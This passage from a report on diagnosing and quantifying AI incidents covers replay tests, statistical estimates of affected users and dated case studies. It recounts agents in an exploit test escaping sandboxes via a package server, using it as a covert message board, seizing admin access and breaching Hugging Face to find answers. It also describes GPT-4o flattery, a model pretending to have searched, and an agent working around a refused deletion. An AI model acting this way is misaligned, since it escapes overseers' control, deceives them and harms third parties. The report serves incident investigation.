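In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test diagnoses without labels. They ask a model to choose one step of a failed run and supply a better action. They then restore the environment to that step, insert the new action and let the original agent continue five times. Because some runs recover by luck, they subtract the success rate when the agent repeats its original action. Across 62 failures, the best of 13 frontier models, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points. For five of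 the failures, no model found a repair. One model, asked twice about the same failures, chose the same step only 74% of the time.

This is probably the fairest test so far, but Canale and Soulis kept only runs that failed again at least 80% of the time when restarted, and many incidents are harder to reproduce. If the clinic's agent fails in 9% of runs, almost any change will seem to fix it, because the agent would usually succeed without the change.

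The clinic's developer already knows that the second delete command removed the records, so even a perfect identification of the step would not tell it much. It needs to know whether the weights, the prompt or a tool led to that command. AI judges can give inconsistent answers to this question. *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?* (2026) describes 12 analyses of one failure, in which a financial research agent had used an out-of-date company filing. Seven identified the prompt as a cause, three the architecture, two a tool's description and one the way the system coordinated its steps, with some analyses naming two causes. Judges also disagree about steps. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), three judges from different model families chose the same step in only three of 57 runs. A developer can use these judges to decide what to test first, but shouldn't report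 their conclusions as findings.

### What the model says about its own failure

If an investigator asks the clinic's agent why it deleted the records, it will give a fluent answer, but it has to work from the transcript like any other judge. It can't observe anything that leaves no trace in its input, such as the serving software's build or a passage that the scaffold removed. During the Claude Code bug, the agent carried on "increasingly without memory of why" it had chosen its course. Asking it to explain its odd behaviour would have been little use, because the reasoning it needed for an explanation was missing, and that loss had caused the behaviour.

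Reasoning that the model wrote at the time is better evidence, but it can also mislead, as the blackmail experiments in the previous section showed. It is safer to check claims about what happened against the outside systems. When Meituan's agent says in a simulated test that it has issued a refund, the evaluation checks the order's actual state.

A model's explanation is still useful as a hypothesis. Suppose the clinic's agent says it tried a second command because it mistook the tool's refusal for a technical error. The engineer can edit the refusal to state clearly that a manager must approve the deletion, then restart the agent from that point 100 times. If the agent works around the refusal just as often as with the original wording, the explanation was wrong or at least incomplete.

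### The user's part

The receptionist's request was ordinary and honest, but ambiguous. Other incidents begin with a jailbreak, an input written to make a model break rules it normally follows. In others, the user does nothing unusual, but an outsider has planted an instruction in something the model will read, such as the email in EchoLeak.

Changing the wording of the request can help distinguish these cases. For an ordinary request, the engineer tries several other natural wordings. If the agent deletes too many records with all of them, the receptionist's phrasing was not the problem. For a suspected jailbreak, the engineer asks for the same thing plainly. If the model refuses the plain request but complied with the original, the original wording led it to comply. This doesn't clear the developer of responsibility, because a safeguard still failed.

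To test whether a planted instruction caused the failure, the engineer deletes the suspicious text from the tool result, changes nothing else and restarts the agent from that point. The scaffold's label for the text is also worth checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Kuan-Yen Chen and others that gave models identical wrong claims under different labels. Changing the label from the model's own thought to a user, tool or memory raised the rate at which models explicitly corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points. If a scaffold presents a stranger's email as a message from the user, part of the fault may therefore lie with the scaffold.

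Statistics from past attacks are a poor substitute for such a test. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 9,199 successful attacks in an agent-safety benchmark. In 85% of them, the planted text had arrived through online services rather than local files. But the planted text also arrived through online services in 85% of the benchmark's tasks. After adjusting for the type of attack, they found no clear difference between the two routes.

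### Two companies with half the facts each

Neither the developer nor the deployer can fill in the clinic's two-by-two table on its own. The deployer can test both prompts, but only on weights the developer still offers. The developer can test both sets of weights if it has both prompts and a working copy of the delete tool.

Chen and colleagues measured how much missing information of this kind matters. With complete records, their automated judge found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases. This fell to 23% without the description of the system's design and configuration, which a developer often lacks. It fell to 19% without the inputs each agent received, and to 17% without either.

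Outsiders also find it easier to document a symptom than its cause. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings fit the three causes Anthropic later identified, but she could not have learned about a display experiment or a test on internal servers from session files. Another commenter complained that Anthropic changed the system prompt without telling users, who therefore couldn't know what to test.

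When the facts are split between two companies, each also has a reason to stop investigating once it finds a fault on the other's side. In the clinic's case, both would quickly find a real one. An easy first step is to exchange dated lists of everything they changed in the weeks before the incident. The deployer's list would include the shortened prompt, and the developer's would include the new weights. Until each company had seen the other's list, neither would have much reason to test the two changes together.

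## Estimating how many users and requests were affected

Even if the developer has established that its new weights and the deployer's shortened prompt together caused most of the deletions in its replays, it still has to find out how often the same thing happened in real sessions. The European code requires a first report to describe the victim or the group affected. New York and California don't require a count, but a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people can make an incident reportable there.

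### Four counts

When developers write that a fault "affected" 1% of users or requests, they may mean any of four things.

| Count | At the clinic and others like it | Evidence needed | Rough time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests exposed to the fault | Requests that combined the new weights with the shortened prompt | Routing and version logs | Hours |
| Requests with a bad output | Commands that deleted records the clinic should have kept | Text of the sessions, tool results | Days or weeks |
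| Users with at least one | Clinics, or members of their staff | Account identifiers, matched to exposed requests or bad outputs | Hours for exposure, longer for bad outputs |
| People harmed | The patient in hospital, and anyone hurt elsewhere | Reports from outside | Weeks, or never |

A routing log typically records the time, account, model version and server for each request, but not the conversation. An engineer can use it to count exposed requests within hours, even for customers whose text the developer doesn't store. In the clinic's case, the developer would also have to ask the deployer when it shortened the prompt.

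Many exposed requests do not produce bad outputs. When the developer replayed the clinic's session, the agent wrongly deleted records in only 9% of runs. To count the bad outputs, a person or a program has to read the text, and privacy rules can limit that access. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), on the bugs that affected Claude that August, explains that the company's controls restricted engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users had not submitted as feedback. Staffing is another limit. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that searches millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up.

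Some bad outputs are much easier to find than plausible but wrong answers. One of the August bugs, for example, occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and a simple script can search for those characters in any text that was kept.

### From a share of requests to a share of users

If a share *r* of requests is faulty and each user sends *n* requests, the share of users who get at least one faulty request is

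1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

as long as the requests are independent. With 0.8% of requests faulty and 50 requests per user, this is 1 − 0.992⁵⁰, or 33% of users.

Requests often aren't independent, because many systems keep sending a user to the same server. Suppose each user makes 50 requests in five sessions of ten, and each session stays on one server. Each user then has five chances of encountering the fault instead of 50, and only 4% of users encounter it. If users never change servers, only 0.8% do.

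The same number of faulty requests can affect many users or few. If 4,000 requests go wrong among 10,000 users, they could affect about 3,300 people, mostly once each, or 80 people 50 times each. The 80 are probably worse off, since a model can often recover from an isolated mistake.

A developer with routing logs can count the distinct accounts among the exposed requests, so it doesn't need the formula. The formula is more useful to outsiders who have only a published share of requests. It also shows why a report should state the period, since a month-long fault will reach more users than a day-long one even if the share of faulty requests is the same.

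### The shares Anthropic published

Developers rarely publish both the share of requests and the share of users affected by an incident, but Anthropic did so for its August 2025 routing bug, which sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. The bug affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic also reported that about 30% of the Claude Code users who made requests during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

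That is close to the 33% in the example above, but the match is mostly a coincidence. If the fault had affected a steady 0.8% of requests, 30% of users would have encountered it after 44 independent requests each. A coding agent sends a new request after almost every step, so many users probably passed 44 within a day. After 500 independent requests each, 98% of users would have encountered the fault, and the later rise towards 16% would have pushed that share higher.

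The real figure was lower, probably mainly because the routing was "sticky", as Anthropic put it. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's next requests were likely to go there too. The two shares also have different bases, since the request share covers everyone who used Sonnet 4, while the user share covers only Claude Code and may include people whose sessions ran on other models. The 16% describes a single hour, so it can't be used to calculate a user share for the whole period.

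The bug was also much rarer on other companies' clouds. It affected at most 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and fewer than 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. A deployer on Vertex AI that read only the 16% figure would have badly overestimated its exposure.

All of these figures count exposed requests or users. Anthropic described the misrouted responses as degraded, but did not publish how many were noticeably worse or how many each affected user received. For the other two bugs that month, it named the models and dates but not the share of requests or users affected, probably because misrouting shows up in a log, while an error in choosing a token may be visible only in the text.

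### Counting with a classifier

When the logs don't show which outputs were bad, the developer can run a classifier, often another language model told what to look for, over the stored conversations. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless conversations it does not flag.

If the true failure rate is 0.1%, a million conversations contain 1,000 failures. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of them. If its specificity is 99.5%, it also flags 0.5% of the other 999,000 conversations, or 4,995. It therefore flags 5,895 conversations, or 0.59% of the total, and only about 15% of them contain a failure. A developer that reported the flagged share as the failure rate would give a figure almost six times the true rate.

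Rogan and Gladen published a correction for this in 1978. If *π* is the true rate, *Se* the sensitivity and *Sp* the specificity, the flagged share *p* is made up of real failures and false alarms:

*p* = *Se* × *π* + (1 − *Sp*) × (1 − *π*)

Solving for *π* gives the estimator that *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends for AI graders:

*π* = (*p* + *Sp* − 1) / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)

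In the example, this gives (0.005895 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000895 / 0.895 = 0.001, which is the true rate of 0.1%.

This method works here because the example gives the exact specificity. A developer that assumed a specificity of 99.4% would get an estimate of −0.01%, which is impossible. False alarms alone would then be expected in 0.6% of conversations, more than the classifier flagged in total. Assuming 99.6% would give an estimate of 0.21%, twice the true rate. Sensitivity matters far less for a failure this rare. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would change the estimate only from 0.10% to 0.11%.

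Negative estimates occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to an AI judge that checked whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the specificity was estimated from only three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. Some researchers replace negative estimates with zero, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does. A developer that did this in an incident report would have to say so, because an authority might otherwise read the zero as a finding that nothing went wrong.

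People would have to label about 19,000 harmless conversations to measure specificity to within 0.1 percentage points. At a minute each, this would take around 320 hours, and the corrected rate could still be anywhere from zero to 0.21%.

A classifier with low sensitivity undercounts failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied an AI judge that checked agents handling customers' transactions and found only about a fifth of the defects. On one set of conversations it flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the defect rate from its results. A developer whose classifier finds no failures therefore has to show that the classifier can detect them before treating the result as good news.

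The correction also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate everywhere. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of AI labelling of online conversations, found that correcting for measured error rates did not fix its results when the errors followed patterns in the data. After an incident, a new model version might phrase its replies differently, and a classifier tested on the old version might then raise more false alarms. The developer could mistake these for an increase in failures.

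### Adding human review

The developer can often get a better estimate by having people read separate samples of the flagged and unflagged conversations, a method called stratified sampling. The developer then multiplies the failure rate in each sample by the size of the group it came from, without needing to know the classifier's sensitivity or specificity.

In the example, suppose reviewers read 500 of the 5,895 flagged conversations and find 76 failures. That suggests between about 700 and 1,100 failures in the flagged group. They also read 2,000 of the 994,105 unflagged conversations and find none. By the rule of three, the failure rate there could still be as high as 0.15%, which would mean up to about 1,500 missed failures. The total is therefore between roughly 700 and 2,600.

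If each conversation takes a minute to read, five people could do this in little more than a day. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, so reading more flagged conversations would hardly help. The developer could instead treat conversations that scored just below the classifier's cut-off as a third group and sample them more heavily. It would still have to sample the other unflagged conversations, because a type of failure the classifier doesn't recognise may get a very low score.

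*Beyond Simulations* (2026) used random review in this way to check a mental-health chatbot. Clinicians read 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without seeing the automated systems' conclusions. They looked for users who showed signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm but received no crisis information. If such a review finds no cases, the upper bound on their rate is 0.5%, or 100 of the 20,000 conversations.

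Samples chosen to contain many failures need more care. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) reports 92.4% agreement between an AI judge and a human annotator, with the caveat that this applies to its targeted sample and not to conversations in general. A developer that put the specificity from a sample full of difficult cases into the Rogan-Gladen formula could easily be wrong by more than the 0.1 points that matter.

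A developer can also start from the failure rate in a random, human-labelled sample and adjust it using the classifier. If the classifier flags a larger share of the sample than of the full set, the sample probably contains too many failures, so the estimate moves down. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one such method, PPI++. With the classifier in the example, the adjustment would narrow the margin of error by only about 7%, because so few of its flags are right.

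Even a good estimate of the total doesn't identify the people affected. In the catalogue study, the judge made 8 false alarms and 16 misses, which partly cancelled out in the overall rate. If a developer had to warn individual users, errors like these would lead it to warn some people needlessly and fail to warn others who were affected.

### Published estimates of rare behaviour

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

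A small share of a large user base can still be many people. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts such shares to 560,000 people a week with possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning, out of more than 800 million users. These figures are based on signs in users' messages, so they don't measure how many people were ill or how many ChatGPT harmed.

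OpenAI gave no error margins, but it warned that the categories overlap and that the estimates "may change materially" as its methods and users change. It also compared the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. A classifier with 99.99% specificity would wrongly flag about 0.01% of messages, the same share as OpenAI's entire estimate for psychosis and mania.

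*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives a newer estimate with margins of error, based on 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, Claude's replies had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for instance by confirming a delusion. In 0.048%, there was evidence that the user had adopted a distorted view (95% confidence interval 0.045% to 0.052%).

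That interval accounts for the number of conversations, but not for the classifier's mistakes. The study first used a smaller model to discard irrelevant conversations, and this step kept almost 90% of the relevant ones. If it discarded a tenth of the cases in which users had adopted a distorted view, the corrected rate would be about 0.053%, which is outside the interval. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual distortion are probably a lower bound, since people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. They could examine only single conversations, so they could not count users.

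In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used AI graders to measure model misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. With GPT-5.4, they found "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. They had fixed their forecast of 1.7 per 100,000 before looking at the real rate. Rates often varied more while a single model was in use than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. A developer that measured a failure rate in the week after an incident should therefore be cautious about applying it to the week before.

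### People missing from the developer's data

Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API traffic, the coding agent Codex, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They had good reasons, mostly privacy, but their sample would include nothing from an incident like the clinic's because the deployer uses the API.

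The developer sees the software company as one customer with one account. That account might serve 40 clinics and 600 staff, but only the software company can count them. If five receptionists at a clinic share a login, even the software company may count them as one user. When a model's weights are public, the developer may have no accounts to count.

The patient in hospital never used the agent. People harmed by someone else's use of a model may appear in a transcript as a name in a database row, or not at all. The patients most at risk are those whose records the clinic's staff changed between the backup on 22 February and the deletion on 1 March. The appointment book would give a reasonable list, so the quickest way to estimate the size of this group is to ask the clinic.

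### Stating a range

An early report can give a range for the number of affected requests before anyone has reviewed a sample. The lower end is the number of bad outputs the developer has confirmed, and the upper end is the number of exposed requests. The upper end holds only if the developer has identified the whole fault. In August 2025, for example, a count of misrouted requests would have missed everyone affected by the other two bugs.

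Suppose the new weights and the shortened prompt were both in use from 15 February, and the developer can read the sessions. On 9 March it could write: "Between 15 February and 9 March, the affected version handled 12,000 sessions for this deployer. In 340 of them, at 22 clinics, the agent deleted records. We have confirmed a wrongful deletion in one session and have not reviewed the other 339, so between 1 and 340 sessions involved a wrongful deletion. We know of one patient harmed and have no information about patients at the other clinics."

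The 9% failure rate from the replays applies to one receptionist's request and one database. Other clinics may have asked for something much safer or much riskier, so multiplying the 340 sessions by that rate would be a mistake. Reading all 340 sessions at five minutes each would take about 28 hours, so the developer could replace the range with a count within a few days.

A range based on a classifier should reflect the uncertainty in the classifier's sensitivity and specificity as well as in the flagged share. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does this by recalculating the corrected rate 10,000 times, each time with slightly different values for all three, and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

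Vague wording can mislead even when it is true. On 9 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described the routing bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Eight days later, the postmortem reported that the bug had affected 16% of those requests in the worst hour and about 30% of Claude Code users. A reader of the first notice could reasonably have assumed that few users were affected. If the developer doesn't yet know the share of users, it should say that the figure refers to requests and that the share of users may be much higher.

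## How long diagnosis took in published AI incidents

The clinic is invented, but several developers have published dated accounts of real incidents since 2024. For seven of the eight incidents below, the dates show roughly how much time passed between the problem coming to light and the developer's fullest explanation. That time ranged from about a day to about seven weeks.

### The incidents by date

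In this table, a dash means that the developer's account gives no date.

| Incident | Fault introduced | Developer noticed | First public statement | Harm stopped | Cause first stated | Account later changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's garbled output | 20 Feb 2024 | — | 20 Feb | 21 Feb | 22 Feb | No |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 April 2025 | 27 April | By 29 April | 29 April | 29 April | 2 May |
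| Grok's altered prompt | 14 May 2025 | — | 15 May | — | 15 May | No |
| Grok's offensive posts | 7 July 2025 | 8 July | 8 July | 8 July | 9 July | 12 July |
| Claude's serving bugs | 5 and 25–26 Aug 2025 | — | 29 Aug | 2–18 Sept | 29 Aug | 9, 12 and 17 Sept |
| Claude Code's decline | 4 March, 26 March and 16 April 2026 | Early March | By 23 April | 20 April | 23 April | No |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | From May 2026 | 19 July | 21 July | 13 July at Hugging Face, 20 July at OpenAI | 21 July | 28 July, 5 and 26 Aug |
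| Claude's break-ins during cybersecurity tests | Before July 2026 | July 2026 | 30 July | Before the review that found them | By 9 Sept | Yes |

The dates in this section are mostly publication dates, and a developer often knows the cause earlier. Anthropic deployed a fix for its routing bug on 4 September 2025 but first mentioned the bug publicly on 9 September. A company that checks its statements carefully before publishing will therefore look slower than it was. Counting from discovery also leaves out the weeks when a fault went unnoticed, so a company that notices late can look faster.

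### Two changes to Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI announced the next day that someone had edited Grok's system prompt without authorisation, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, to make it give a particular response on a political topic.

This Grok incident was about as easy to diagnose as an incident can be, because there was a single, timestamped change and a model is unlikely to keep returning to the same political claim without an instruction in its input. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on, which would let outsiders check for such edits.

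Instructions were at fault again in July, but xAI took longer to say which ones. At about 11 p.m. on 7 July, xAI updated code that helped assemble the model's input. The update stayed live for 16 hours, during which Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler. xAI noticed the posts on the morning of 8 July and acknowledged them that day. On 9 July Elon Musk, who runs the company, said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts.

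xAI's fuller account, on 12 July, blamed the update, which had brought old instructions back into use. Its engineers had run ablations to find the lines responsible. Among them were lines that told Grok to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and not to be afraid of offending people. Musk's explanation was not exactly wrong, since a bot with those instructions would be easy for users to steer. But it put the fault in the model's behaviour towards users, while the later account cleared the model and put the fault in the scaffold.

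### Faults in the serving infrastructure

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce text that made no sense. OpenAI posted a first notice on its status page at 23:40 UTC. Seven minutes later, it posted that it had identified the issue. It published the cause about 25 hours after the first notice. According to OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), an optimisation had introduced a bug into the step where the model chooses the numbers that stand for tokens. On certain GPU configurations, the kernels gave incorrect results.

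In seven minutes, engineers could have noticed a recent release and decided to reverse it, but they probably could not have traced the nonsensical output to a kernel. "Identified" may therefore have meant only that they knew what to undo. It is also unclear when the incident ended. The status page marks ChatGPT as working normally at 07:14 UTC on 21 February, while Gizmodo gave the time as 11:14 a.m. Eastern, nine hours later.

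Anthropic took weeks to diagnose its serving bugs of August and September 2025, partly because there were three. The first, a routing bug, began on 5 August and sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a forthcoming version with a much longer input limit. On 25 August, a misconfiguration on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips, began to corrupt the choice of tokens. At about the same time, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the compiler for those chips.

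The compiler fault arose because Claude computed its probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits for speed. Two steps could then identify different tokens as the most likely, and the most likely token sometimes dropped out of consideration. Anthropic had added a workaround for one form of this problem in December 2024. In August its engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The workaround had also been hiding a second fault in a fast, approximate method for picking the most likely tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes.

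Anthropic gave several reasons for the slow detection besides its privacy controls:

- Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.
- Each bug caused different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.
- The company had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of a routine change to load balancing that sent many more requests to the wrong servers, but nobody immediately linked the two.
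- The compiler fault came and went depending on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

Some criticism concerned ordinary software testing rather than evaluations. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a commenter, Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one small piece of code against a known correct result. His criticism fits the compiler fault, which lay in a single operation. Unit tests would have helped less with the routing error, because each server may have been working as designed.

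Anthropic explained the incident publicly in stages. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) dates the first notice to 29 August. *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality* (Willison, 2025) quotes the notice, in which Anthropic attributed 56.5 hours of poor output from Opus 4.1 to an update to the serving software. The company had reversed the update for that model and was reversing it for Opus 4. The models and dates match the token corruption described in the later postmortem, which adds that Sonnet 4 had the same problem until 2 September. The first notice would have given a deployer using Sonnet 4 no reason to check its own product.

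On 9 September, Anthropic announced two further bugs. Three days later it added Opus 3 to the models affected by one of them and reported that it had found the root causes. The postmortem of 17 September explained all three faults. It also corrected the end date of the routing bug, which the 9 September notice had listed as running from 5 August to 4 September. According to the postmortem, Anthropic deployed the fix on 4 September, but the last platform was not due to receive it until 18 September.

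Engineers never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. The developer at the clinic could likewise withdraw a suspect update, then truthfully report that it had done so and did not yet know whether the update had caused the deletions.

### The two explanations of GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on 24 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous model. The restoration took about 24 hours.

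OpenAI published its first explanation on 29 April, two days after it recognised the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave one cause, which was that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Three days later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) described several causes acting together. The update combined changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial alone. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, a score used in training to make some answers more likely. OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery. It had also seen memory worsen the problem in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

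In its second explanation, OpenAI also described its decision to launch. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the evaluations and a trial with a small number of users looked good. None of the pre-release evaluations measured sycophancy. In its first explanation, OpenAI had disclosed that the training was badly balanced, but not that it had released the model despite testers' concerns.

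The two explanations are consistent on the facts, and feedback is prominent in both, but they imply different repairs. If feedback alone caused the problem, OpenAI could give it less weight. If several changes that looked harmless caused it in combination, OpenAI also needed to test them together.

OpenAI called its second explanation an "early assessment", and it would have been hard to go much further by 2 May. Removing one change from a model's training takes much longer than removing a line from a system prompt, because the developer has to retrain that part of the model and test the result. Neither account mentions such a test. OpenAI could stop the harm quickly only because it still had the old weights.

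### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which agents try to exploit software flaws. The agents ran in sandboxes, isolated environments that should have kept them off the internet. Some escaped through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's solutions.

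Hugging Face announced an intrusion by an AI agent on 16 July without knowing whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's investigation began at 12:03 UTC on 19 July with an alert from a separate attack, in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. According to OpenAI's August technical report, responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents gained full control of a machine and created an administrator account for themselves.

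On 20 July, OpenAI connected its agents to the breach at Hugging Face. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach, and had seen the name of OpenAI's server while investigating. OpenAI had trained the models, written the scaffold and run the servers, but it still needed Hugging Face's evidence to learn what its models had done.

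It is hard to say when OpenAI discovered the incident, because it had missed earlier signs (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*). In late May, an internal team saw an agent using Artifactory as a message board to communicate with other agents, and saw some agents reach the internet. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced the scan to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded Artifactory, responders found that the agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI repaired the server and restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the people leading the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

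Under a reporting law, the deadline would depend on which date is chosen. Under the FRONTIER Act, the findings of 5 July would arguably have been enough for a reasonable belief that a loss of control had occurred, and the first report would then have been due on 8 July. The agents got back onto the internet that day and broke into Hugging Face three days later.

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, two days after the alert, and then revised its account several times. OpenAI (2026) first attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". On 28 July it said the second model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release. It also said that agents had used four accounts on four other services. Fortune (2026) noted the next day that details were still coming out piecemeal.

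The message board became public on 5 August, in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) used the talk to reconstruct events from the start of a training run on 7 May. The full technical report followed on 26 August, 38 days after the alert.

OpenAI also changed its view of what kind of incident it was. In September, it acknowledged in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first understood the incident mainly as a security problem. It had since concluded that the models had turned to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developer did not intend, when their tasks were hard. The urgent repair for a security problem was to the server, but this conclusion meant OpenAI also had to change how it trained its models.

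The evidence for that came from reviewing millions of past runs. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The agents had also become more likely to probe their surroundings during training, which had sometimes rewarded them for doing so. OpenAI wrote only that this "may have contributed" to the attack. It was more certain about the effect of the scaffold and system prompt. In a new evaluation, switching to the ones used in ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

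The record of the response also needed correcting. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything that used the research model's family, but on 29 July they found one more version running.

### What developers had published after 72 hours and 15 days

Times in the table below start from the date the developer noticed the problem, where that date is public. The starting point is the first status notice for ChatGPT, the edit itself for Grok's altered prompt, and the rise in complaints on 29 August for Claude.

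| Incident | Published within 72 hours | Published within 15 days |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's garbled output | The faulty component, what triggered the fault, and the fix | The same |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Withdrawal of the update; too much weight on short-term feedback | Several training changes that may have combined; a missed warning from testers |
| Grok's altered prompt | An unauthorised edit and its time | The same |
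| Grok's offensive posts | An acknowledgement; Musk's remark about compliance with users | The update, the 16 hours it was live, and the instructions responsible |
| Claude's serving bugs | One faulty update, affecting two models | Two further bugs with dates and models; a statement that Anthropic had found the root causes |
| OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face | The two models, the test, the victim, and the use of an unknown flaw to reach the internet | The server with the flaw, four accounts elsewhere, and a corrected description of one model |

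In two of the six cases, ChatGPT's garbled output and Grok's altered prompt, the explanation available at 72 hours needed no later correction. In the other four, it was incomplete or was about the wrong part of the system. After 15 days, OpenAI had still not published the message board's role in the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic had not explained how its three bugs worked.

A confidential report to an authority could have contained more than these public statements. OpenAI disclosed the four accounts on 28 July but had found at least one of them by 20 July. The European code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If the five days ran from 20 July, a report would have been due on 25 July and could have mentioned that account three days before the public disclosure.

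### Whether the type of cause predicts the time

A changed prompt should be the easiest cause to find, since anyone can read it and put the old one back. Serving faults should take longer, because they can depend on the chip and the batch size. The effects of training should take longest, because they are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read directly.

In these cases, diagnosis times varied far more within each type of fault than between types. Among faults in prompts, settings and scaffolds, xAI explained one changed prompt within two days and the other in four, but Anthropic needed about seven weeks to explain the decline of Claude Code, which came from a setting, a scaffold bug and a line in a prompt. Among serving faults, OpenAI explained ChatGPT's garbled output in about a day, while Anthropic took 19 days from the rise in complaints, or 43 from the first bug. The two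 training cases took five and 38 days.

The number of overlapping faults fits the diagnosis times better. All four incidents that developers explained within a week followed a single release or edit, and bad outputs that were obvious to ordinary users appeared within about a day. The GPT-4o update contained several changes, but OpenAI could withdraw them together. Each of the three slow cases involved several faults or a chain of events lasting weeks. In the two Anthropic cases, the symptoms also looked at first like ordinary variation in quality. Seven cases are too few to separate these influences, and a pattern found after the fact could easily fit them by chance.

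Companies seem to have been less certain of the cause when it involved training. xAI and OpenAI stated the causes of the Grok and ChatGPT incidents without qualification, since engineers could test a line of a prompt or a kernel directly. In both training cases, OpenAI wrote that the changes "may have" played a part. A developer facing a training effect can probably offer a plausible explanation early, but should expect to label it provisional for weeks.

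### Incidents that developers did not publish

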